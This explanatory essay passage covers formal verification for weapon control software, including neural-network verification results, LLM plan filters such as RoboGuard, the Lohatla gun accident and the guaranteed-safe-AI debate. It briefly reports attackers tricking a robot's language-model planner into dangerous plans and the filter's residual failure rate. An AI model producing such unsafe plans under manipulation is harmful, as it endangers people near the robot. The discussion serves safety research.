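Across the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases. Its results varied widely between groups of problems:

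| Network | Parameters | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with difficult cases selected | not listed | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
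| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Apart from ACAS Xu, all the properties in the table require a classifier to keep the same label when an image changes slightly. In these results, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every case for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 cases unsolved for two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The VGG16 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and changing one pixel probably leaves most units fixed as active or inactive. Transformers also contain more complicated functions than ReLU.

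Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. The cases excluded images with easily found counterexamples, so a false report of "proved" would be hard to catch. ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples elsewhere in the competition, three of them on ACAS Xu.

Even the winning tool received one such penalty, on a set of problems designed to contain hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT received eight on that set and 94 overall. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second and received no penalties. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check, as interactive theorem provers already do. Until then, an engineer who relies on a verdict of "proved" is also trusting the large, fast-changing program that produced it.

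Rounding is another source of error. Proofs from many tools assume exact real numbers, but a weapon's computer would round the result of each calculation. Ladner and colleagues warn that a case very close to the boundary can change from safe to unsafe depending on how the software runs the network. An engineer can reduce this risk by requiring a safety margin, for example by proving that the score for "hold fire" exceeds every other score by at least a set amount.

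### What local robustness means

An image classifier is locally robust at a given image if no small change to that image alters its label. Katz and colleagues require that every input *x*′ that differs from the original input *x* by at most δ in each coordinate receive the same label as *x*.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, there are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, possible images. No test could try them all, but a successful proof covers every one. Such a proof is valuable against an opponent who subtly alters an image to make the classifier fail, provided the changes stay within that limit.

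A perception network is locally robust at a photograph if it gives the same label to every slightly altered version of that photograph. A tool can prove this even when the label is wrong, for example when the network labels a photograph of a bus "armoured vehicle". A network that labels every image "armoured vehicle" is locally robust at every image.

Researchers often measure robustness and correctness together as certified accuracy, the share of human-labelled test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network trained for changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent. Training a network of the same design for larger changes, of up to 8/255, reduced these figures to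 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

Certified accuracy concerns only the images on the list. A photograph of the same vehicle from another angle differs from the original by far more than 2/255 in many pixels, so the original proof does not cover it. Engineers must use statistics to estimate how often the classifier will be right on new images, and the test images may not resemble those the weapon captures in combat. If the verification tool were fast enough to run on each new image, it would show whether the label was stable under small pixel changes, but not whether it was correct.

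Some researchers have looked for changes more meaningful than pixel noise. One group of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves slightly indoors. The best tools solved 99 of 100 cases, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than those of a gun camera would be on a vehicle with its engine running.

The deeper problem is writing the specification. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as a formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for exactly the pixel patterns that show an armoured vehicle, let alone a lawful target. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that correctness is hard to define for vision systems in general. They suggest properties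 that follow from the task, such as object permanence. For example, a vehicle that passes behind a wall should come out as the same kind of vehicle. But this property concerns a sequence of images, and they note that the tools for image networks did not consider time.

Another approach is to describe the images with a second network. In one set of competition problems, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, then produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The perception network estimates the distance from the picture. A tool can treat the two as one network and check that the estimate is close to the original distance. α,β-CROWN proved this for eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples for 12. Unlike local robustness, this property requires the estimate to be accurate. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and someone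 still has to show that those pictures resemble what a real camera would record.

### Filtering plans from a language model

Robot designers increasingly use language models to turn an instruction into a plan. These models often have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition. A designer can check each plan before the robot carries it out, rather than try to prove what the model will propose in every situation.

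Checking a language model's plan is much easier than verifying the model itself. Suppose the model proposes that the turret turn to 90°, fire, turn to 150° and fire again. A checker can examine each step and reject the plan because 150° is above the selector's limit of 148°. If engineers prove the checker correct, every plan it accepts will obey the stated rules in the checker's model of the world. The proof does not depend on how the language model works, so it remains valid if engineers replace the language model.

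*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambitious filter, RoboGuard. A separate language model, which is not given the user's possibly malicious instructions, applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and writes the results as formulas in temporal logic. A second program then compares the proposed plan with these formulas. If they conflict, it builds a plan that satisfies the formulas while staying as close as possible to what the user wanted.

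The experiments tested RoboGuard on simulated and real robots while attackers tried to trick the planning model into producing dangerous plans. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from more than 92 per cent to below 3 per cent. Performance on safe plans did not suffer, so the filter did not achieve this by rejecting every plan.

For a weapon, however, a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent under attack would be high. If each attempt is independent and succeeds 3 per cent of the time, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 23 attempts. The formal guarantee also covers only the second stage, which makes the plan satisfy the formulas, and not the language model that produces them. If the rule is "never fire towards a hospital" and the model misses a field hospital on the map, a plan can satisfy the formulas and still endanger that hospital.

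*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, a filter that accepts, rejects or defers an instruction before it reaches the planner, then checks the resulting plan against invariants. In *SafePlan* (2025), Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues use a language model to reason about invariants, preconditions and postconditions. SPARK contracts use the same concepts, but a language model's reasoning about them is not a proof unless a separate program checks it.

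Fulton and colleagues describe a similar filter for a learned controller, which lets a car accelerate towards a stop sign only if a proved formula shows that the car can still brake in time. The proof takes the sign's position as given, so the car can still drive past a sign that its vision software has missed. They also point out that safety constraints are necessary but not sufficient for good control. A plan can satisfy every constraint and still be pointless or fail to do what the operator asked.

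Leahy and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to systems perceiving, deciding and acting in different terms. Engineers may be able to verify each level separately, but connecting the results is much harder. The turret's filter would rely on the perception network's labels, so it would allow a shot at a bus if the network had labelled it an armoured vehicle.

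## Properties that proofs cannot establish

Engineers cannot prove that a turret will never fire at a bus that the perception network has mistaken for an armoured vehicle. They also cannot prove several other properties that are at least as important. Some of these have no agreed formal definition, and others depend on mechanical parts, sensors or human behaviour. There are also limits on what any algorithm can determine about programs, although these matter less in practice than their reputation suggests.

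### Rules without an agreed formula

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians. Its proportionality rule also forbids attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To prove that a weapon obeys both rules, an engineer would have to define "civilian" and "excessive" mathematically.

"Civilian" looks like a yes-or-no variable. But whether a weapon may lawfully fire at someone depends on whether that person belongs to an armed force, is taking a direct part in the fighting or has surrendered. A person with a rifle might be a soldier, a farmer guarding livestock, or a soldier about to give up. "Excessive" is harder still. An engineer could write

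expected civilian deaths ≤ *k* × military advantage

but military advantage has no unit, and no treaty sets *k*. A prover will accept any value. If *k* is large enough, almost every attack satisfies the formula.

Traffic law has the same problem with the "reasonable care" that drivers owe each other. Sogokon and colleagues describe how engineers at Mobileye replaced this standard with five rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", and defined safe distances mathematically. Critics objected that these rules keep a car from causing an accident, and so from taking the blame, but do not necessarily make it avoid accidents.

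Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a measurable substitute for "harm" may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the substitute. In war, the enemy can also exploit the substitute. If a weapon's software defines "combatant" as "an adult carrying a long metal object", enemy soldiers will hide their rifles, and the people who still match the definition will include farmers with tools.

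Someone must decide what the words mean here, and a better prover would not help with that. Commanders can make narrower decisions, such as forbidding any shot that would land within 300 metres of a hospital on a given list. Engineers can write that rule as a formula and prove that the selector obeys it, assuming the positions are right. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI agents that act in the physical world, likewise finds that small, stable requirements such as geofences and speed limits are easier to specify than the intent of a new instruction.

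*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when language models translate ordinary language into logic, the formulas are usually well formed but often do not mean what the original meant. A proof based on a mistranslated formula can be correct and still give false assurance.

### The accident at Lohatla

A proof about software can only assume facts about equipment, such as "the speed sensor is accurate" or "the brake holds", even though these are easy to write as formulas. An accident at a South African army range shows how such an assumption can fail.

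On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns, standing in a line 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets at the Combat Training Centre in Lohatla. The defence minister told parliament that the gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage and that technicians repaired it while the others kept firing (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left towards the rest of the line and fired a burst that killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

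Even the length of the burst is uncertain. Lekota said it was 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while an early Mail & Guardian report described hundreds of shells.

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the board found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or explained what maintenance the pins needed. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, adds that the board and the police both ruled out negligence and a software fault.

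Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence artillery in the 1990s, told ITWeb soon after the accident that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. He said he suspected both the software and a lack of interlocks. Engelbrecht reports that after the board's findings, Young still thought there had been negligence, because the end-stops, which keep a gun from swinging outside a set arc, had apparently not been in place.

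The full report might have settled this, but the government did not publish it. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) describes an opposition party's demand for the report's release. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, the party was still demanding it under a later minister and asking why the gun's fixed safety pins had not limited its arc.

If the board was right, a proof of the gun's software would not have prevented the accident. Lekota explained that computerised safety boundaries applied only in the gun's electric mode. That day the crews were using manual mode, in which they aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in position. A proof about the boundary software would not have covered that mode.

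The turret lock would be vulnerable to the same failure even with its software in full control. In the lock design, the turret starts turning only when the drive program takes the lock. A broken gearbox adds another kind of step to the model:

- **Slip:** at any time, whatever the value of the lock, the turret begins to turn.

A model checker would now find a violation in two steps: the gun takes the lock and fires, then the gearbox slips. The inductive proof fails too, because a slip breaks the condition that the drive holds the lock whenever the turret is turning. No change to the lock program can fix this, because the program cannot hold the turret still.

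The controller could still stop firing when the speed reading rises, but this rule is weaker and depends on the sensor. If the sensor and firing circuit together take 50 milliseconds to react, a turret swinging at 90 degrees per second will turn 4.5 degrees before the gun stops.

Better tools make it easier to add faults like the slip to a model and see what follows, as the group checking BMW's control system did with 42 possible failures. But they cannot show how often a pin shears, which takes inspections and materials tests to find out. Redundancy also helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail independently at a rate of 1/*n*, both fail at a rate of 1/*n*². Ten guns out of 48 is 21 per cent, so a second pin on each gun would cut the figure to about 4 per cent if the pins failed independently. They probably would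 not, because they would share a design and the guns' maintenance crews lacked the same instructions.

### What no algorithm can decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This result, known as Rice's theorem, does not apply to properties of how a program's text is written.

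The turret rule concerns behaviour over time instead of a computed result, but the same argument works. Suppose a checker could take any control program and always determine correctly whether the program can fire while the turret is turning. Now take an arbitrary program P, with no access to the gun, and build a controller that does three things:

1. It sets the turret turning and keeps it turning.
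2. It runs P.
3. If P finishes, it fires.

This controller breaks the turret rule if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

His argument starts by supposing that a program H solves the halting problem. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program finishes when given its own text. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, D would finish exactly when it does not finish, so H cannot exist.

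Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not rule out a proof about one particular program. The turret lock, for example, has a proof of five short steps. Practical tools avoid the theorem's limit because they are allowed to run out of time or return "unknown". The theorem also does not strictly apply to a weapon's computer, because its memory is finite and a search could in principle visit every state. But one megabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000 states, far too many to search in practice.

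Engineers also design the program they verify, so they could limit the course-of-action selector's reloads and then prove that it always finishes. A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this point about the halting problem in general, arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a related limit for AI systems. It represents each instance of a system's behaviour as a string of bits and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the string. No fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every instance that complies with a policy if the instances' complexity has no upper limit. This again matters for design, because a turret plan written as a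 list of bearings and shots is much easier to certify than the internal computation of the network that proposed it.

Better tools will return "unknown" less often, but no single tool will ever decide every program. This limit hardly matters for a weapon's controllers, because if a tool cannot verify a 200-line controller, the engineer can usually rewrite it so that the tool can.

### Operators, opponents and other machines

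The turret proofs cover every possible operator, because the model allows trigger presses and turn commands to arrive at any moment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in general this way. Their model would list each person's possible behaviours, without probabilities, and the property would have to hold for all of them. Fulton and colleagues point out that the results are meaningful only if the list is complete.

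A proof can establish a safety rule that the weapon can obey without help. It cannot by itself establish a rule such as "an engagement of the wrong target stops within two seconds" if the weapon relies on an operator to notice the mistake and press a button, because the operator may be looking at another screen. To prove the rule, the engineer has to assume how quickly the operator will react, and only trials with real operators can support that assumption.

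Even a realistic reaction time may be too long. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the danger from an autonomous system depends on how much damage it can do between when it starts to fail and when a person corrects it. By Lekota's account, the fatal burst at Lohatla lasted less than a second. Scharre also warns that all weapons of the same type may share a fault, so many of them could fail at once.

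Scharre's list of causes includes hacking, enemy manipulation and unexpected interactions. An interaction can cause trouble even when each machine follows its own rule. Suppose two hostile units each have a gun that fires only after detecting incoming fire. Engineers on each side could prove that their own gun's decisions follow this rule. If one gun's sensor registers a thunderclap as a shot, that gun fires, the other correctly detects incoming fire and returns it, and the exchange continues until somebody stops it or the ammunition runs out.

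A model containing both guns would reveal the loop within a few steps, so better tools help when one side owns all the machines and can model them together. They help much less with an enemy's weapon, whose software is secret and may soon change. The engineer can assume that the enemy might do anything, but then few useful properties will hold. If the engineer assumes anything narrower, an enemy who learns of the assumption will know to violate it.

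### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose a way to prove useful properties without modelling the whole world. They put the important decisions in a separate program, called a rational agent, which stores explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's data, such as "an aircraft is approaching head-on", that usually comes from the sensors and may be false.

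The model checker gives the agent every possible combination of incoming perceptions and examines what it chooses. The central requirement is

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

where B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that doing φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends to do φ. Checking this is feasible because the agent makes its choices from a limited number of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a threshold has been crossed, and leaves the exact sensor values to other software.

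One example is a satellite that should stay on a set path. Researchers could not prove that it always does, since gas escaping from a broken fuel line could push it off. They could prove that whenever the agent controlling it believes the satellite is off the path, the agent forms an intention to return. Failed proof attempts also exposed bugs, including one in which the satellite tried to move to two places at once.

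Fisher and colleagues compare this with how people judge each other. A person who considered all the available information and competently chose the safest option acted safely, even if the information was wrong. They leave the question of whether the agent's beliefs are accurate to other kinds of analysis.

For a weapon, the rule "never engage what you believe to be a civilian" would be

□(B civilian(*x*) → ¬I engage(*x*))

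for every object *x* that the weapon is tracking. The checker would try every combination of beliefs and orders, including a direct order to engage someone the agent believes to be a civilian. If the agent passes, no order can make it choose to do so.

The formula has a large gap, however. If the camera fails, the agent may have no beliefs about *x* at all, and the formula then allows it to fire. The law of war requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a better rule would be

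□(I engage(*x*) → B combatant(*x*))

which forbids engagement unless the agent positively believes that *x* is a combatant.

What counts as a belief also matters. A perception network might give a 70 per cent probability that *x* is a combatant. If such probabilities are accurate, about 30 of every 100 people with that score are not combatants. An agent that turns any probability above 50 per cent into a belief can engage all 100 without breaking the rule. Fisher and colleagues leave probability to future work.

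The beliefs can also go out of date. If the agent decides to engage and new evidence arrives before the shot, the rule has to cancel the intention. Otherwise the design repeats the fault of the first turret controller, which acted on a check that was no longer valid.

Verifying a weapon's choices rules out its firing at people it has identified as civilians, and it lets investigators distinguish a bad decision from bad information. The information is harder to assure than the choices. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of a machine's picture of the world when a learned perception system builds it.

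### An attempt to formalise rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when its forces may use force. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a well-known attempt to write such rules and the law of war as constraints on a robot. His 2007 report *Governing Lethal Behavior* proposes an "ethical governor", a component that checks every lethal action before the robot carries it out. The robot may fire only if

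- the action violates none of the prohibitions, and
- at least one obligation, such as a mission order, requires it.

A robot with no orders therefore never fires. This logic is simple enough to verify, and Fisher and colleagues mention Arkin's work as a formalisation that their own methods might be able to use. But the governor takes its inputs as given. Other parts of the system, or people, must judge whether the target is a combatant, how much damage to expect and how important the target is militarily. Nobody has an agreed formula or a reliable sensor for these judgements.

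The Rules of the Air show what happens to the wording when researchers take such rules all the way to a model checker. One rule tells pilots to turn right when two aircraft approach head-on and there is a danger of collision. Fisher and colleagues verified this version:

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The formula no longer includes the danger of collision, so the agent has to turn right for any head-on approach, even one with ample room to pass. "Approaching" is a belief the agent gets from a simulated sensor unit. The taxiing rule became "if the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance", so an agent that misheard the controller and wrongly believed it had clearance would still satisfy the rule.

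Engineers can reasonably drop the "danger of collision" condition from a rule about when an aircraft must turn, since an unnecessary turn does little harm. Dropping a condition from rules of engagement can do more harm. A rule for soldiers might allow fire at someone who shows hostile intent and poses an imminent threat. If engineers drop the imminent threat requirement because they cannot define it, the weapon may fire at more people than the rule allows. They must drop a condition only where doing so further restricts when the weapon can fire.

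### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees from software to what AI systems do in the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The proposal applies to AI in general, regardless of a system's internal design. Critics accept some of its premises more readily than others.

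In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that an adequate world model is not possible for most of the threats that matter. Proofs apply to symbols, he says, and the models linking those symbols to the physical world are rough approximations. For example, engineers verified aspects of the Perseverance rover's onboard software, but no proof covered its landing on Mars or a defective transistor. He adds that precise predictions also need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are far out of reach for something like a human body.

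*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. Such a model is a sound abstraction, like the pressure intervals in the Navy panel study, and it does not need complete starting conditions. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a cautious backup when they differ.

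A critic in the comments on that reply called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and said that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection seems wrong, because the guarantee holds as long as the model is accurate, and the monitor checks for signs that it no longer is.

The doubt about feasibility is more serious, as a calculation in the original proposal shows. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Suppose a turret model takes a step every 10 milliseconds and ε is one in a million. After an hour, or 360,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 70 per cent, and after a day it is close to zero. The true probability may be much higher, because many modelling errors do no harm, but the proof does not establish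 that, and the value of ε has to come from measurement.

Verification needs a specification, and Dickson doubts that anyone can define harm well enough to write one for a chatbot or a DNA synthesis machine. The reply largely concedes this point for the chatbot. It says the approach is better suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids, than to problems that depend on what individual people do. For other problems, engineers can mark certain states as forbidden without defining everything people value.

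By that standard, choosing targets on a battlefield is a poor candidate for formal verification because it depends on individual people, some of whom are trying to defeat the model. The drive, the lock and the firing circuit are much better candidates.

**AI will make the work affordable.** Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would help with models and specifications. The reply predicted assistants that would suggest parts of a model and generate surprising examples to expose mistakes in it. Dickson's distinction has held up fairly well so far. AI has become very good at proofs, as Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries shows, but has improved less at specifications. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it was unclear whether they had the right meaning.

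**A proof cannot establish that others can check its guarantee.** Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. The reply to Dickson proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. For a weapon, these measures could show that the computer is running the verified program, but they would not have detected mechanical faults such as the sheared pins in ten South African guns.

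The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) applied the proposal in a programme led by Dalrymple. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's original 2024 aim as showing that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead expand its toolkit, because general AI had advanced so fast. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme later also moved its main applications from physical systems to cybersecurity.

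These changes move ARIA's programme towards software, where Dickson agrees that formal verification works, though ARIA does not present them as a concession to critics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction, but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as challenging to construct.

### What a provable rule costs

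A model that allows more than can really happen leads to a rule that forbids more than necessary. The clearest example in the dispute is a test for dangerous viruses. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. The reply proposed a much simpler test, which treats a virus as dangerous if any of its proteins could let it into a human cell. But this test would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

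The same cost appears in the formula that Fulton and colleagues use for a car approaching a stop sign. The car may accelerate only if its distance from the sign is at least

(*v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*A*ε² + 2ε*v*)) / 2*b*

where *v* is its speed, *A* its maximum acceleration, *b* its braking power and ε here the time between decisions. At 20 metres per second, with *A* = 3, *b* = 5 and half a second between decisions, the distance is 56.6 metres. Braking at once would take 40 metres. The other 16.6 metres allow for the car accelerating until its next decision. If the engineers assumed weak brakes to be safe and the real brakes achieve 8 metres per second squared, the car could stop in 25 metres, so the rule makes it brake more than twice as early as necessary.

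The safety rules limit both where and when the turret's gun may fire. The selector's 2° margins at the two ends of the permitted sector exclude 4 of the 120 degrees, even though the largest errors of the drive and the gun will rarely coincide. The turret rule itself is more restrictive. If the turret coasts for half a second and the speed reading then has to stay low for another tenth of a second, an incoming missile at 300 metres per second travels 180 metres before the gun may fire.

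A proof that the software obeys the rule does not show that it will defend the base, because an interlock that blocks a shot does not stop the incoming missile. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls a similar problem the "verifier tax". In one study of AI agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

A limit on aiming error, like the one in tank fire-control computers, could recover some of the lost time by letting the gun fire while the turret turns slowly. Proving that every such shot lands close enough would require an accurate model of how the turret moves as it turns. The lock needs no such model to prevent firing during a turn, but it still relies on the speed sensor and on a gearbox that does not slip.

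## Redoing the proof after the software changes

If a programmer edits one line of the turret controller after an engineer has proved that it obeys the turret rule, the proof still holds for the old version but doesn't establish whether the new version obeys the rule. To establish that, someone has to check the affected steps again. Haugh and colleagues had this in mind when they called formal methods rigid.

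The amount of work depends on what changes. The turret proof covers each kind of step separately, so if *Stop firing* is the only step that changes and the invariant stays the same, the engineer has to recheck only that step. If the invariant changes, the engineer has to recheck every step.

### What can change

Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, distinguish changes to the code, to the proof and to the technology, by which they mean the prover. A new version of the prover can reject an old proof even though neither the code nor the theorem has changed. For a weapon, the list is longer:

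| What changes | Example | What needs checking again | What can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | the gun may fire on the move | the invariant and every step | facts about the hardware |
| Control code | the drive releases the lock at a different point | the edited steps and their match with the design | proofs of other procedures, if the contracts are the same |
| Hardware | a heavier turret that coasts for longer | assumptions about motion, sensors and the processor | the logic of the proof |
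| Use | new ammunition | assumptions about timing and surroundings | the logic of the proof |
| Compiler | a new version | any proof about the machine code | proofs about the source code |
| Prover | a new version | whether it still accepts the proof | the theorem |
| Network weights | retraining on new images | every proof about the network's outputs | proofs about a filter behind the network |

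Changes to the hardware or to how the weapon is used are the easiest to miss, because no tool reports them. Suppose the gun program holds the lock for 10 milliseconds after the firing circuit closes, the longest delay of any round the gun can load. The army then buys a round with a delay of 15 milliseconds. During the last 5 milliseconds, the lock is free and the drive can start turning the turret with the shot still in the barrel. The weapon now breaks the rule, even though the software is unchanged and every proof still passes.

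### Letting the turret fire on the move

The lock design suits a gun on a stationary mount. Suppose the army now wants to put the gun on a vehicle and fire it while driving.

The drive then has two jobs. It *slews* the turret, which means turning it to a new target. It also *stabilises* the gun, turning the turret to counter the motion of the hull. Stabilising has to continue during a shot, when the gun program holds the lock, so the drive can't wait for the lock before it corrects. The model needs a new kind of step:

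- **Stabilise:** at any time, whatever the value of the lock, the turret begins or stops turning to counter the hull's motion.

In the model, this looks almost exactly like the slipping gearbox from the Lohatla example, except that the designers want it to happen.

The old invariant was

(firing → lock = gun) and (turning → lock = drive)

The first half still holds, because stabilising changes neither *firing* nor the lock. The second half fails, because when everything is at rest and the lock is free, a single *Stabilise* step makes *turning* true without the drive holding the lock. If the gun program then takes the lock and fires, the gun is firing while the turret turns, so the turret rule fails too. The weapon can reach this state, so a stronger invariant can't help and the rule itself has to change.

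One candidate forbids firing only while the turret slews to a new target:

□¬(firing ∧ slewing)

The matching invariant replaces *turning* with *slewing*:

(firing → lock = gun) and (slewing → lock = drive)

Most of the old proof carries over with that one word changed. *Start firing* needs a free lock, so the turret can't be slewing then. The steps that start and stop a slew are the old turning steps renamed, except that a slew now ends when the aim settles on the target. *Stabilise* changes none of the variables in the invariant, so it preserves the invariant. The new rule follows as before, because the lock can't be at *gun* and *drive* at once.

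But the new rule no longer guarantees that the turret is at rest for every shot, so the gun can fire on rough ground while it is several degrees off target. The designer therefore needs a second rule, like the one in tank fire-control computers, that every shot must leave within 0.5 milliradians of the aiming point.

Checking the error when the firing circuit closes isn't quite enough, because the shot leaves about 10 milliseconds later. If the error can grow by up to 20 milliradians per second, it can grow by 0.2 milliradians in that time. The controller must therefore require an error of at most 0.3 milliradians when it closes the circuit. The growth rate of 20 is an assumption in the proof and has to come from driving trials. It may be too low on worse ground or with a worn stabiliser.

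*Slewing* must be defined as carefully as *turning* was. If the software moves the aiming point gradually from the old target to the new one and counts the motion as tracking, the aiming error stays small throughout, so the gun could fire at whatever lies in between without breaking either rule. To prevent this, the definition must treat any change of target as the start of a slew.

The change also affects the contracts for the permitted sector. The drive guaranteed that the turret was at rest whenever it reported "ready", and the gun relied on that. Neither the guarantee nor the gun's assumption works on a moving vehicle, so the engineer has to rewrite both and compare them again. The target selector's contract limits its orders to bearings between 32° and 148°. If those bearings are measured from the front of the mount, the permitted sector now turns with the vehicle. The contract checker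 would accept this, because the ordered bearings are still within the limits.

Engineers can replace the selector's neural network, even with one ten times as large, without redoing the sector proof, because that proof relies on the bearing filter and not on the network. They still have to check that a larger network meets its deadline, and the proof does not show whether the new network picks better targets. Updating the map software, which runs in its own seL4 partition, does not affect the lock either, as long as nobody changes what each partition may access.

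### Changes that cost days and changes that cost months

The best figures on the cost of redoing proofs by hand come from seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) describes what happened when the team changed the kernel after proving parts of it:

| Change | Effort to re-prove | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisations, about a day each to write | 2–3 days each | the kernel's visible behaviour stayed the same |
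| A system call that runs a short series of existing calls, one day to write | under a quarter of a person-month | it barely interacted with other features |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several person-months to write | 1.5–2 person-years | it needed many new invariants, which the whole kernel had to preserve |
| Reply capabilities, under 5 per cent of the code | about 1 person-year | it broke existing invariants |

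The last row concerns reply capabilities, which are single-use access tokens that the kernel creates when a program receives a message and deletes after the reply. Before this change, the kernel created and deleted tokens only under carefully controlled conditions. With reply capabilities it did so in the middle of other operations, so the team had to prove the same conditions for many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions turned out to be false, and the team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

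The number of edited lines is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to redo the proof. Firing on the move takes few lines of code, but it conflicts with an invariant, so it belongs with the reply capabilities rather than the optimisations. Redoing the turret's proof takes little work only because the turret has one short invariant, whereas seL4 had more than 150.

Proofs can also make a change easier. In one case, the seL4 team used facts from its invariants to cut an optimisation from about 20 lines to one. The team also no longer had to fix ordinary programming errors in the verified code, and fixing such errors is a large part of normal maintenance.

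A less visible effect of having to redo proofs is that teams decide against some improvements. The verified version of seL4's fast route for messages took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but held off because the gains were small and the code kept changing. The same reasoning could delay a useful fix to a weapon's software.

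The 2014 paper also reports that the figure of $10,000 per line for conventional high-security software, used in cost comparisons with seL4, was a misprint for $1,000.

### Repairing proofs with AI agents

Proof repair means adapting an existing proof after the software or its specification has changed. The engineer runs the old proof through the checker, finds the first step that fails, adjusts it and tries again. AI agents are well suited to this work because they can use the checker to see whether each attempt has succeeded.

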